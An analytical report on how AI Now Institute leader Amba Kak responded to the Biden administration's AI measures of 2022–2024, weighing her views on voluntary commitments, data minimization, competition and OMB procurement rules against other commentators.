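# Amba Kak's responses to Biden-era federal AI policy, 2022–2024

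## Kak, the AI Now Institute and the four federal measures

Amba Kak is a lawyer and technology policy researcher who leads the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, with Sarah Myers West. Founded in 2017, the institute studies artificial intelligence mainly as a question of concentrated economic and political power. Between October 2022 and March 2024, the Biden administration produced four main AI measures: a statement of principles, a set of company pledges, an executive order and a memorandum to federal agencies. Kak responded to them, sometimes in her own name and sometimes with others. Her responses are hard to understand without an account of what each measure required, which was often less than the White House's language suggested.

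Kak studied law in India and at Oxford, advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) and worked on policy at Mozilla, according to her AI Now Institute biography. She was directing global policy at AI Now, then at New York University, when Lina Khan hired her. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. She announced the appointment on 19 November 2021, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021). The FTC made Kak, Myers West and their AI Now colleague Meredith Whittaker senior advisers on AI and placed them in an informal strategy group, while the commissioners kept the power to make decisions.

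Kak left the FTC in 2022 and went on to run AI Now with Myers West. TIME (2024) reported that she was regularly advising the White House and members of Congress, even as she criticized the administration. She told the magazine that technology policy was less about how neural networks work than about "understanding power".

### The four measures

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. The office, which advises the president and has no regulatory power, addressed the Blueprint to anyone who designs, develops or deploys an automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to things like credit and healthcare. This includes simple software as well as AI, because simpler tools can do the same harm. Under the Blueprint's five principles, people should be protected from unsafe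 or ineffective systems, algorithmic discrimination and abusive data practices. They should also know when an automated system is in use and how it affected the outcome, and be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can correct mistakes.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights makes some demanding recommendations. It says developers should test a system before deployment, accept that the results may lead them not to deploy it, and collect only the data strictly necessary for the context. It also says employers, schools and landlords should not use continuous surveillance where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities.

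In a legal disclaimer, *About this Document*, the office described the Blueprint as a non-binding white paper that did not constitute US government policy and created no right enforceable in court. The office added that police might need to adjust or withhold notice to the public, and it left national security bodies to their existing rules. In *Relationship to Existing Law and Policy*, it noted that existing law already required some of the protections, while others would need new laws or policies.

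Other bodies would have to give the principles any force. Officials expected enforcement sector by sector, with the health department, for example, looking at AI in healthcare, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022). A year later, the research institute Data & Society (2023) listed several public bodies that had drawn on the Blueprint. California's governor had ordered state agencies to write guidelines on generative AI that built on it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had worked its principles into a framework for its own systems. The Blueprint therefore had some effect on how governments behaved, though these examples put no duty on private companies in general.

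Kak was still a government adviser when the Blueprint appeared. She and Myers West later wrote that ChatGPT arrived during their last month at the FTC, and OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, about eight weeks after the Blueprint. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) lists the FTC's work on possible commercial surveillance rules among the actions that advanced the Blueprint. Kak therefore could not review the Blueprint as an outsider at its launch, and her judgements as an independent critic begin in 2023.

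In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of commitments at the White House, and other companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested by insiders and outsiders before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. No agency could order a company to keep these promises. The FTC can pursue firms that deceive consumers, so it might have brought a case against a company that publicly claimed to comply and then broke its word, but it would have done so over the false statement, not the missing test.

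President Biden signed the 2023 executive order on 30 October. An executive order instructs the executive branch and can reach private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Much of the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) therefore consists of policy principles, tasks and deadlines for departments. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the FTC, which Biden encouraged to act but did not command.

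Section 4.2 reached further. It rests on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president call on industry for national defence. Under it Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping a novice to make a biological weapon. The companies had to disclose:

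- their training activities and plans, and the security around them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, along with any safety measures taken.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster running at exactly that rate would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. In practice it would take longer, since clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum.

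Biden described the duty as stronger than it was. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he promised to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before allowing their use. Section 4.2 required companies to report their test results, but it didn't require an official to approve them or give anyone the power to stop a release. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, wrote its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already chosen to run. Still, unlike the Blueprint and the commitments, the order imposed a legal duty backed by a statute. That duty lasted until President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

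The fourth measure dealt with the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies run, published a draft on 1 November 2023 and took comments until 5 December, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Its director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to the heads of departments and agencies on 28 March 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the main duties of each agency were to appoint a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of its AI uses and carry out due diligence when buying AI tools. Each agency also had to identify which uses affected people's safety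 or rights and follow minimum practices for those.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make such uses comply or stop them, although waivers and extensions were available. The OMB guidance therefore bound only the government. The executive branch enforced it, and it affected companies only when they sold to the government.

### The standard in "Confronting Tech Power"

Kak had set out her criteria before three of the four measures existed. In *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, published on 11 April, Kak and Myers West (2023) argued that the core problem with AI was the power it gave to a few very large technology companies. They treated AI as a combination of data, models and computing power. A handful of firms hold the richest data on people's behaviour, and only a handful run the data centres that everybody else depends on. Start-ups rent servers from these firms and usually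 compete to be bought by one of them. As a recent example, they cited Microsoft's threat to restrict access to Bing search data for customers who were building rivals to GPT-4.

If that diagnosis is right, a rule that corrects only a model's outputs does not address the source of the power, and a rule about collecting data is AI policy even if it never mentions AI. Kak and Myers West therefore emphasized data minimization, a legal duty to collect, use and keep only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Besides protecting privacy, it reduces the advantage of the firms with the most data and makes some systems impossible to build. They admitted that the principle had achieved little in Europe, where vague wording let companies argue over what counted as necessary. They wanted specific prohibitions instead.

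Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to rely less on third-party tracking cookies, illustrated the danger Kak and Myers West saw in handling privacy and competition separately. Publishers complained that the plan would entrench Google, and the UK competition authority investigated. The traditional remedy would have been to make Google share its data more widely, which would have spread the surveillance. Kak and Myers West preferred to curb data collection by both Google and its rivals.

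Kak and Myers West wanted companies to have to show that they were not doing harm, as makers of food and medicine already must. This demand follows from the same view of power. Journalists and outside researchers had exposed many harms, but usually after the fact and with far fewer resources than the companies. Kak and Myers West also compared AI with finance, where a large firm's actions can have severe effects that nobody can predict in detail, and where the burden of proof had moved to the firms after repeated crises.

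Kak and the AI Now Institute believed that regulators did not have to wait for an AI statute. The FTC had already explained that it could act against fraud committed with generative AI, systems that caused substantial injury, and companies' false claims about their systems. Laws on discrimination and intellectual property also applied. They suspected that the industry benefited from the idea that AI was unregulated, because it slowed enforcement. They still thought existing law was insufficient and called for new tools to supplement it. For some uses, they wanted bright-line rules that banned the use outright, with no case-by-case balancing. Their clearest example was emotion recognition, especially in the workplace.

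"Moving beyond audits" was less opposed to audits than its title might suggest. They credited independent audits with exposing biased facial recognition and predictive policing, and would have accepted audits alongside firm prohibitions. They objected that audits were becoming the main policy response before anyone had agreed what auditors should look for, so companies could choose their own standards and treat audits as a routine business expense. They gave the Biden administration some credit because NIST's 2023 risk framework recognised that bias has social as well as technical causes. But the framework was voluntary, and they doubted that a developer would follow it against its own commercial interest.

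It is difficult to hold both views, because a company can prove its product harmless only against some definition of harm and by some kind of test, and Kak and Myers West had just argued that sprawling systems lacked both. Part of their answer is the contrast they drew with inspections by regulators, who look for breaches of one clearly stated legal standard and can question executives as well as examine code. Bans are another part, since a banned use needs no test. The problem remains for general-purpose models, because nobody can list their uses in advance. Industry groups led by the Software Alliance had objected in 2022 that making the developers of such models liable would severely harm open-source work in Europe. Kak and Myers West replied that this was a caricature, because the leading models depended on the resources of a few large firms and most were not open in any strict sense.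 Their reply answers the objection about open source better than it answers the problem of unlimited uses.

### Whose statements these are

In "Confronting Tech Power," "we" means Kak and Myers West. Four other people contributed research and editing, and the text does not show who supplied which argument. The paper is therefore good evidence of a position Kak was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of what she herself would emphasize. It is also not a verdict on the Blueprint, which is absent from the executive summary and appears in the chapter on audits only in a footnote, as part of a news story's title.

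The same care applies to statements that AI Now published as an institution or signed as part of a coalition. An institute's statement commits its leaders without showing which of them wrote it, and a coalition's text is usually a compromise among its members. In TIME's profile, the remark about power is Kak's own, while the call for a regulator of new AI models, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, is the institute's. She may have told officials something different in private, as an FTC adviser in 2022 or as an outside expert in 2024.

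## What she welcomed: existing law, competition policy and rules for government buyers

On 18 October 2023, a year after the Blueprint's release, Kak told a House of Representatives subcommittee that several federal agencies were already applying existing law to algorithmic discrimination in housing, employment and other areas. Her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* cited as evidence the fact sheet that the White House had issued with the Blueprint. She did not assess the five principles or object that they were voluntary. This appears to be her earliest public comment on the document, apart from the footnote in her 2023 report with Myers West, though an earlier one may exist.

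A White House fact sheet about the work of federal agencies is not independent evidence. Three researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University later looked at what departments had done. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of 15 federal departments for documents that named the Blueprint and for work that matched at least one of its principles. Five departments had named it: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done matching work, but much of that work had begun earlier or had another cause. The health department had published its AI strategy in January 2021, for example, and Treasury appointed a responsible AI official in December 2022 to comply with an executive order from 2020. (The count is a little untidy, since twelve out of fifteen leaves three exceptions and the researchers name only two, Interior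 and Transportation.)

Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint had little or no effect on the departments in its first year, but their method supports only the conclusion that it left few traces in the public record. They acknowledge that an official who borrows an idea from a non-binding paper has no reason to cite it, and they conducted no interviews that might have uncovered such borrowing. They also did not systematically cover independent agencies such as the FTC, which do some of the enforcement that Kak had in mind.

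They also began their research in October 2023, just before the draft OMB guidance appeared. In its comment on that draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) welcomed OMB's decision to build key elements of the Blueprint, such as impact assessments and human consideration, into the practices it required of agencies. If CDT was right, the Blueprint may have mattered most as a source for a later, binding rule. None of this undermines Kak's use of the Blueprint, because she had claimed that agencies were applying existing law, not that the Blueprint had caused them to.

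### A privacy law as AI policy

Kak gave her written testimony on behalf of herself and Myers West. They repeated their earlier argument that regulators already had many of the tools they needed, and added that starting from scratch would give the largest companies considerable influence over the new rules. But they saw the lack of a general federal privacy law as a serious gap. They urged Congress to pass one with enforceable data minimization, modeled on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill the committee had already supported.

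Kak and Myers West pointed to other countries' responses to ChatGPT. Italy's regulator temporarily banned it at the end of March 2023 over the mass collection and storage of personal data. The regulator lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI agreed to more transparency and gave users some rights to opt out. They contrasted this with the United States, where agencies had to make do with their existing powers and limited resources. Italy's ban is good evidence that a privacy law lets a regulator move fast, but weaker evidence for data minimization, because OpenAI's concessions relied heavily on notices and individual choices, and Kak and Myers West thought individual choice a poor defence against a very large company.

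Their American examples show more clearly how data law can restrict AI without a statute about AI. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, which face recognition depends on. A lawsuit under that law ended in a settlement that permanently barred Clearview AI, which claimed to hold more than 10 billion faceprints, from offering its database to most private businesses. Kak and Myers West noted that the settlement did not restrict police use outside Illinois and allowed Illinois police to use the system after five years. In another case, the FTC penalized Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and using them to improve Alexa.

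When Kak and Myers West said that the tools existed, they meant the kinds of law. Illinois had one kind and Italy had another, but Congress still had to act.

They saw two advantages in data minimization over consent. It applies whether or not a person has clicked "agree", which matters at work, where an employee can hardly refuse the employer's monitoring software. It also limits the damage from a breach, since nobody can steal data that a company never collected. To show the harm careless retention can do, they cited Afghans' biometric records in American-managed databases, which the Taliban obtained.

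Kak and Myers West also argued that Google had a competitive advantage because it could train models on data from YouTube, Gmail and Drive, while a smaller rival had to rely on other companies or the public web. Public data was becoming less of an advantage because developers had already used much of it and sites such as Reddit had begun to restrict access. A privacy law that only stopped companies from selling data to each other would therefore not affect the largest collections. Kak and Myers West wanted limits on what a company collects through its own services, and on its freedom to reuse data collected for one purpose to train AI for another.

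The bill would also have required companies to assess the impact of their AI systems. Kak and Myers West supported this on three conditions, because they feared that assessments would otherwise become a box-ticking exercise that protected companies from liability. Systems had to be evaluated before release and throughout their use, and not only by laboratory tests. The evaluators had to be independent and have enough resources and legal protection. Companies that failed to address the harms the evaluators found had to face consequences, including strict penalties and, where the design made harm inevitable, having to abandon the system.

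These conditions are more practical than the 2023 report's objections to audits. They specify who should test, when, and what should happen after a bad result, but not what counts as a bad result, which was also the hardest problem in the report.

Kak stressed urgency more in her spoken remarks at the hearing. She told members that people might not know where AI was going but did know what harms it was already causing, according to the AI Now Institute's *US House Subcommittee Dives Into Privacy, AI Legislative Recommendations*. She was still asking for a federal privacy law nine months later, when she testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 11 July 2024.

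Most of the Senate testimony repeated the earlier case with newer examples. Kak told senators that Meta had alerted European users to new terms allowing it to train AI on their data, but American users got no such notice because no law required it. She also discussed Recall, a Microsoft feature that continuously takes screenshots of a user's computer activity, and said that a strong data minimization rule would have "nipped this in the bud". That seems too confident, because Recall is meant to keep a complete record, and Microsoft could have argued that it therefore needed all the screenshots. A rule would stop such a product only if it also required the purpose to justify the risk, or banned this kind of collection outright. Kak seems to have meant a rule that weighs purpose against risk, since she wanted Microsoft to document whether the feature's usefulness outweighed the danger of creating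 such an attractive target for attackers.

In 2024, Kak made a new argument based on the finances of AI companies. She said large AI models were very expensive to build and run, and their developers had not yet found a reliable way to make a profit. New research suggested that language models could infer personal details even from general prompts. She expected companies under financial pressure to return to surveillance-based advertising, and wanted Congress to act before they settled on that business model.

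### Competition in the executive order

Kak's clearest praise for the administration came at the UK AI Safety Summit, three days after Biden signed the 2023 executive order. She was one of a few civil society representatives there, and she spoke to government leaders and AI company executives. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned them about the concentration of data, computing power and capital in a few companies. She then gave examples of governments that had started to take this seriously, including two from the Biden administration. Biden's order said the FTC should consider making rules to ensure fair competition in AI, and OMB's draft contained what she called a mandate to consider competition in federal procurement.

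Kak described the FTC clause accurately. The order encouraged the FTC but did not command it, so the clause could not create any rules, and the encouragement lapsed with the order in January 2025. Kak was therefore welcoming a signal about priorities. That signal was still useful to her in a discussion that she thought treated ever larger models as inevitable and paid too little attention to who could afford to build them.

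Myers West, not Kak, gave AI Now's comment to the press on the order. In a text message that the AI Now Institute later reproduced, she said it was "great to see" the White House set the tone on labour, civil rights, privacy and competition. She added that strong enforcement would be key because companies were trying to establish a self-regulatory tone. Her praise covered more subjects than Kak's and was more clearly conditional.

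### Whether an agency should use AI at all

In its comment on the draft OMB guidance, the AI Now Institute objected to the presumption that adopting AI would improve an agency's work. It argued that agencies should first ask whether AI was necessary and suited to the task, and that the draft could encourage wasteful adoption and let agencies escape their obligations through waivers. AI Now published the comment under its own name, not Kak's.

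In October 2022, Michigan announced a settlement in a class action brought by people who said the state had falsely accused them of unemployment fraud. The AI Now Institute cited the case as one example of litigation over reckless automation costing more than the technology had saved. Its published highlights give no figures for either amount, so they do not prove the comparison. The case is more useful as a test of what OMB's rules could have done.

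If a federal agency had used a similar AI system to decide who had committed benefits fraud, Young's final memo would have required it to check the quality of the data and test the system in realistic conditions before relying on it. An office that had not helped develop the system would then have had to review the results. The agency would also have had to notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them take the matter to a human. These duties address the right danger, a false accusation that nobody checks. But the agency would not have had to let people opt out, because Young exempted systems used solely to detect fraud from that requirement.

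The memo would not have covered the actual Michigan system, because a state ran it. Some commenters had asked OMB to cover state and local governments that administer federally funded programmes, but OMB replied that this was outside the memo's scope. It only encouraged federal agencies to consider the same practices when setting conditions for funding. Young also excluded software that follows only rules written by people, however complex, so even a federal agency could have used such software to automate its accusations without being covered by the memo.

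The wording on whether to use AI at all did move in AI Now's direction. In OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023), an agency that could not measure a system's benefits had to show that AI was "a good fit" for the task. In the final version, such an agency had to show that AI was better suited than the alternatives. This is a harder test, because a tool can fit a task and still be worse than hiring more staff or fixing a form. But the comparison was required only for uses affecting rights or safety.

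OMB conceded less in its published reply to comments. It said the draft had already told agencies to use evidence to decide whether AI suited a task. Some commenters had also asked it to stop directing agencies towards "AI maturity", meaning a greater capacity to adopt AI and manage its risks, but OMB kept the phrase in the final memo. OMB had received 208 submissions and did not say who had made the suggestions it discussed. AI Now may have helped to change the wording, but the reply does not show that it did.

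### Waivers and the case against uniform procedures

The draft let an agency's chief AI officer waive a required practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. A waiver lasted as long as the agency used the system, although the officer had to reconsider it after significant changes. AI Now wanted safeguards against routine waivers. In response to similar concerns, OMB made officers certify every year that each waiver was still valid and publish a summary of it with the reasons. It also set a one-year limit on extensions of the compliance deadline, which are separate from waivers.

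The grounds for a waiver stayed the same, and OMB did not set a time limit or require outside approval. Publication gave outsiders a chance to notice abuse, but the chief AI officer still decided whether to waive the safeguards. This created an awkward conflict, because Young had also made that officer responsible for promoting the benefits of AI inside the agency and to the public.

Other experts worried about the opposite problem. In a letter on the letterhead of Stanford RegLab (2023), which works with government agencies on data science, a group of specialists supported much of the draft but warned against applying the same procedures to every use of AI in government benefits. They wrote as individuals, and the group included a former justice of California's Supreme Court and a former US deputy chief technology officer. They noted that the draft's definition of "rights-impacting" AI could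 cover issuing campsite permits. Read literally, it might even have required the Postal Service to let people opt out of machines that read handwritten digits, a technology it had begun to adopt in 1965.

They also used unemployment insurance as an example, but to show the harm of not modernizing. Stanford RegLab reported that states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but that the rate fell below 60% as applications surged. Human decisions were also unreliable, with errors in 44% of decisions about eligibility for food assistance. Late payments can harm people who need the money for rent as much as delayed safeguards can.

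This is a strong objection to heavy procedures for document scanning or search, but it is less persuasive for a system used to accuse people of fraud. The letter's signatories wanted OMB to match the procedure to the risk, and they did not ask it to exempt such systems. They also agreed with AI Now on several points, including the value of real-world testing and the danger of depending on a vendor that controls an agency's data.

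AI Now and Stanford RegLab disagreed mainly about how officials behave. AI Now expected them to grant waivers too easily, while RegLab expected them to grant too few exceptions, because an official who relaxes a rule risks scrutiny or punishment and one who lets a useful project die usually does not. OMB made waivers public, which eased AI Now's concern and probably made RegLab's worse. The summaries that agencies had to publish from December 2024 might have provided figures to help settle this, but the Trump administration replaced the memo the following April, which left little time for a record to build up.

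OMB also narrowed the rules in ways that closely match the Stanford letter. The draft covered AI whose output served as "a basis" for a significant decision. The letter proposed "the principal basis", and Young chose "a principal basis". The final text also let agencies use their existing appeals processes instead of building separate ones for AI. The narrower definition spares the campsite permit office a lot of paperwork, but it gives agencies a reason to describe an influential system as one factor among many.

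OMB refused to ban any uses of AI. Commenters had proposed prohibiting emotion recognition and predictive policing, among other things, but OMB answered that agencies should be free to use AI where its benefits outweighed its risks. Kak and Myers West had wanted a bright-line rule against emotion recognition, and the AI Now Institute had told OMB about a border agency's multimillion-dollar contract for such a system, which the institute considered pseudoscience. The draft had listed emotion detection among the uses presumed to affect rights, so an agency that wanted such a system would face tests and paperwork rather than the ban Kak wanted.

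### Government as a customer

The AI Now Institute's other main request was about whom the government buys from. It argued that if agencies rushed to adopt AI, they could become even more dependent on the dominant cloud companies, and a failure at one supplier could spread across the government. One cause of this dependence is the egress fee, which a cloud company charges a customer for moving data out of its systems. An agency with years of records in one cloud may stay with a supplier it dislikes because leaving costs too much. AI Now wanted these fees to be zero or no higher than the actual cost. It also asked for mandatory interoperability, so that smaller suppliers' products could connect on the same terms as those of the dominant firms, and for limits on the advantage a vendor could gain from agency data. Finally, it wanted the government to measure how much its agencies depended on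 particular companies.

The final memo contained some of this. Young advised agencies to promote competition, for example by buying AI that worked across several clouds, and to keep enough rights over their data to avoid being locked in to one vendor. She also suggested contract terms to stop vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission. The procurement section did not mention egress fees or include a plan to measure dependence across the government.

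Everything in that section was a recommendation, so the "mandate" Kak had welcomed in November 2023 had become advice by March 2024. OMB explained that the memo did not require specific contract terms and that a separate measure on procurement would follow. Its summary of the procurement comments mentioned model clauses, trade secrets and transparency, but not market concentration or transfer fees.

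The promised measure was stronger and came closer to what AI Now had asked for than anything in the March memo. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) announced it on 3 October and listed a competitive marketplace among its aims. According to FedScoop, agencies would have to take steps to promote competition, such as considering interoperability and preventing vendor lock-in. The federal government had spent more than $100 billion on information technology in 2023, so even modest conditions could have mattered to suppliers.

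The new requirements had almost no time to work. They applied to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, and to renewals and extensions after that date, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*. The Trump administration rescinded and replaced both Biden memos that April, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025).

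## What she rejected: voluntary commitments and a narrow idea of safety

Unlike the OMB guidance, which bound federal agencies, the 2023 commitments had no legal force. Kak objected both to how the White House had obtained them and to what they contained. In press comments that July, which the AI Now Institute reproduced on its website, she said that a closed-door deliberation with companies that produced voluntary safeguards was not enough. She called the problems on the list "comfortable to business as usual" and said it left out competition and the discriminatory effects of AI systems. The companies had promised to research bias and privacy, but in her view there was already plenty of research on both and not enough accountability. She thought a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly not volunteer to address, because doing so might hurt their business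 models.

Her complaint about the process was mostly fair, because only the companies could decide what they would sign. But according to the White House announcement, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Vice President Kamala Harris had met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders earlier that month, and officials had consulted 20 governments.

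She was also right about competition. None of the eight commitments addressed it, and one may have worked against it. The companies promised to share information about risks with one another, and *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, suggested that the White House's endorsement might ease worries that antitrust law would limit such cooperation. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. That may have been good for safety, but Kak had hoped for less coordination among the largest developers.

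She slightly overstated her case on discrimination. The companies also agreed to look for bias in their red-team tests and to discuss fairness in their public reports. But the text did not specify what a company had to do if it found bias in its model.

### "Zero Trust AI Governance"

On 10 August 2023, the AI Now Institute published an alternative, *Zero Trust AI Governance* (AI Now Institute, 2023), with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Accountable Tech (2023) presented it as an antidote to self-regulation. It appeared a day before the DEF CON hacker convention, where companies had agreed, at the White House's urging, to let the public attack their models. Myers West, not Kak, spoke for AI Now in the press release. The paper is a joint statement by the three organisations, although much of it follows what Kak and Myers West had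 written in April.

The groups' first principle was to enforce existing law vigorously. They particularly liked a remedy the FTC had begun to use, making companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but losing a product may be harder to absorb. The groups also wanted officials to clarify that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, did not protect generative AI.

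Enforcement usually comes after the harm, though. Kak made this point in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), after Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion over accusations that it had designed addictive products it knew were harmful to children. She said society could not rely on fines or litigation and needed "rules of the road".

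The second principle called for such rules, written as simple prohibitions. The groups wanted to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring, surveillance advertising, most secondary uses of personal data, and the fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. Their most drastic proposal was to prohibit the dominant cloud companies from owning, or having a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments the month before, would each have had to choose between its cloud business and its AI models. Microsoft would presumably also have had to give up its stake in OpenAI.

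The groups pointed out that America had imposed similar separations on railroads, banks and telecommunications companies. Separation would remove one conflict of interest, since a cloud company could no longer favour its own models over its customers' models. But AI developers would still rent computing power from the same three firms, and the groups did not explain who would pay for the largest models once those firms could not invest in them.

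Under the third principle, companies would have to prove that their systems were not harmful. The groups modeled this on drug approval, where only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. Before releasing an AI system, a company would have to document the harms it could reasonably foresee, explain how it would reduce them and show that the product worked as advertised. Regulators could demand more tests or changes before approving it. Every year after release, independent auditors with full access would check the system's effects on civil rights and privacy.

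The groups also gave the Blueprint a larger role than Kak gave it in her House testimony that October. They called its five protections "the floor, not the ceiling" and wanted every AI system to verifiably comply with them, which would have made a non-binding white paper a legal minimum.

The groups added that this was "not necessarily" a call for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that AI regulation would have to move much faster. By the time TIME profiled Kak in 2024, the institute was calling for something quite close to an FDA equivalent. The comparison with drugs is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, since a drug regulator judges a product for its intended use and a language model has no single intended use. The groups recognised that different systems needed very different tests, but did not say which tests a language model would have to pass.

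### The summit and "safety for whom?"

Kak spoke about testing again at the UK AI Safety Summit on 2 November 2023. She was addressing an international audience and responding to an announcement by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, not to a Biden measure. Governments and leading AI companies had agreed to test new models before release. The agreement was not legally binding, according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*, but Sunak presented it as a move away from letting companies judge their own work.

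A press excerpt in AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* reported that Kak "praised" the commitments, though her full remarks were less enthusiastic. Kak said it was great to see momentum towards independent testing, but called the agreement between companies fragile until lawmakers wrote it into national regulation. She asked why a developer would change a product in a way that hurt its profits, and whether evaluators would have the access they needed. As in her House testimony two weeks earlier, she demanded independence and enforceable consequences. She said no company should release a system widely until it had dealt with the risks and complied with existing law.

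She also asked about AI products already on the market. The White House commitments left these out too. Tim Fist, a researcher at CNAS, had noted in July that the commitments covered only models more powerful than the current frontier, so they excluded GPT-4 and everything weaker.

Her warning about fragility soon looked reasonable. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given Britain's new testing institute, UK AISI, access to models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. It is unclear whether any company broke a promise. Sunak had spoken of testing models before release, but UK AISI described an agreement to "collaborate on safety evaluations", which could mean testing them afterwards. Companies may also have kept some early tests secret.

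A year later, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, so it declined to publish a safety report for it. That was a reasonable view, since OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but under a voluntary system the company decides which of its models count as frontier models.

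Kak's broader question at the summit was "safety for whom?" She said that scientists could not settle in a laboratory whether a system was safe, because its effects depended on where it was used and on whom. She cited Harris, who had said the day before that losing healthcare coverage or going to prison because of a faulty AI system was an existential risk for the person concerned. On this point the administration partly agreed with Kak. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) also criticized the summit organisers' narrower idea of safety, listing AI errors that had led to people losing state benefits and mistranslations that had led to refugees being denied asylum.

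Kak then connected safety to power, her usual subject. She argued that larger models require more of what only a few companies control: Nvidia's chips, cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and large private datasets. A government that only tests the resulting models may therefore make them safer and still leave these companies more powerful. She added that financial regulators in the United States and Britain had warned that reliance on so few suppliers was creating single points of failure.

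Later that month she took the argument to a general audience in The Atlantic. *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) argued that discussions of AI were often far removed from its actual uses, which already threatened the income and physical safety of people, especially the most vulnerable.

### A similar complaint about Congress

In May 2024, Kak and Myers West raised many of the same objections to the Senate's work on AI, which was separate from the Biden administration's measures. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had held nine "insight forums" on AI and then published a roadmap for legislation with three colleagues. Kak and Myers West said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic", diverting the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They said the roadmap's proposals were no substitute for enforceable law, and they worried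 that its plan to spend $32 billion on AI research would strengthen the companies that own the infrastructure.

"Functioned as" is a claim about the forums' effect, not Schumer's motives, but even the effect is hard to prove. Congress had already failed to pass the privacy bill Kak favoured before the first forum met, so it might well have done nothing without the forums. Her concern about the money is easier to follow. Researchers who train large models have to buy chips or rent cloud computing, so much of a public research budget could go to chip and cloud companies.

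### The case for voluntary pledges

Paul Scharre of CNAS defended the commitments as a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. They had the advantage of speed, since seven companies could start testing and securing their models that summer, while Congress had no law ready. Fist argued that an agreement with these seven was worth having because they included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models. He thought such an agreement would be nearly impossible for narrower systems, because far more companies could build them. Kak saw a dangerous concentration of power in the same group of companies that Fist considered small enough to negotiate with.

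The defenders also had a reason to begin with severe risks. Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, described how scientists had used an AI tool for discovering medicines to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. There was no straightforward way to discover everything a powerful model could do, so he welcomed outside testing and the sharing of what testers learned. If one release could do very great damage, it makes sense to test before anyone is harmed.

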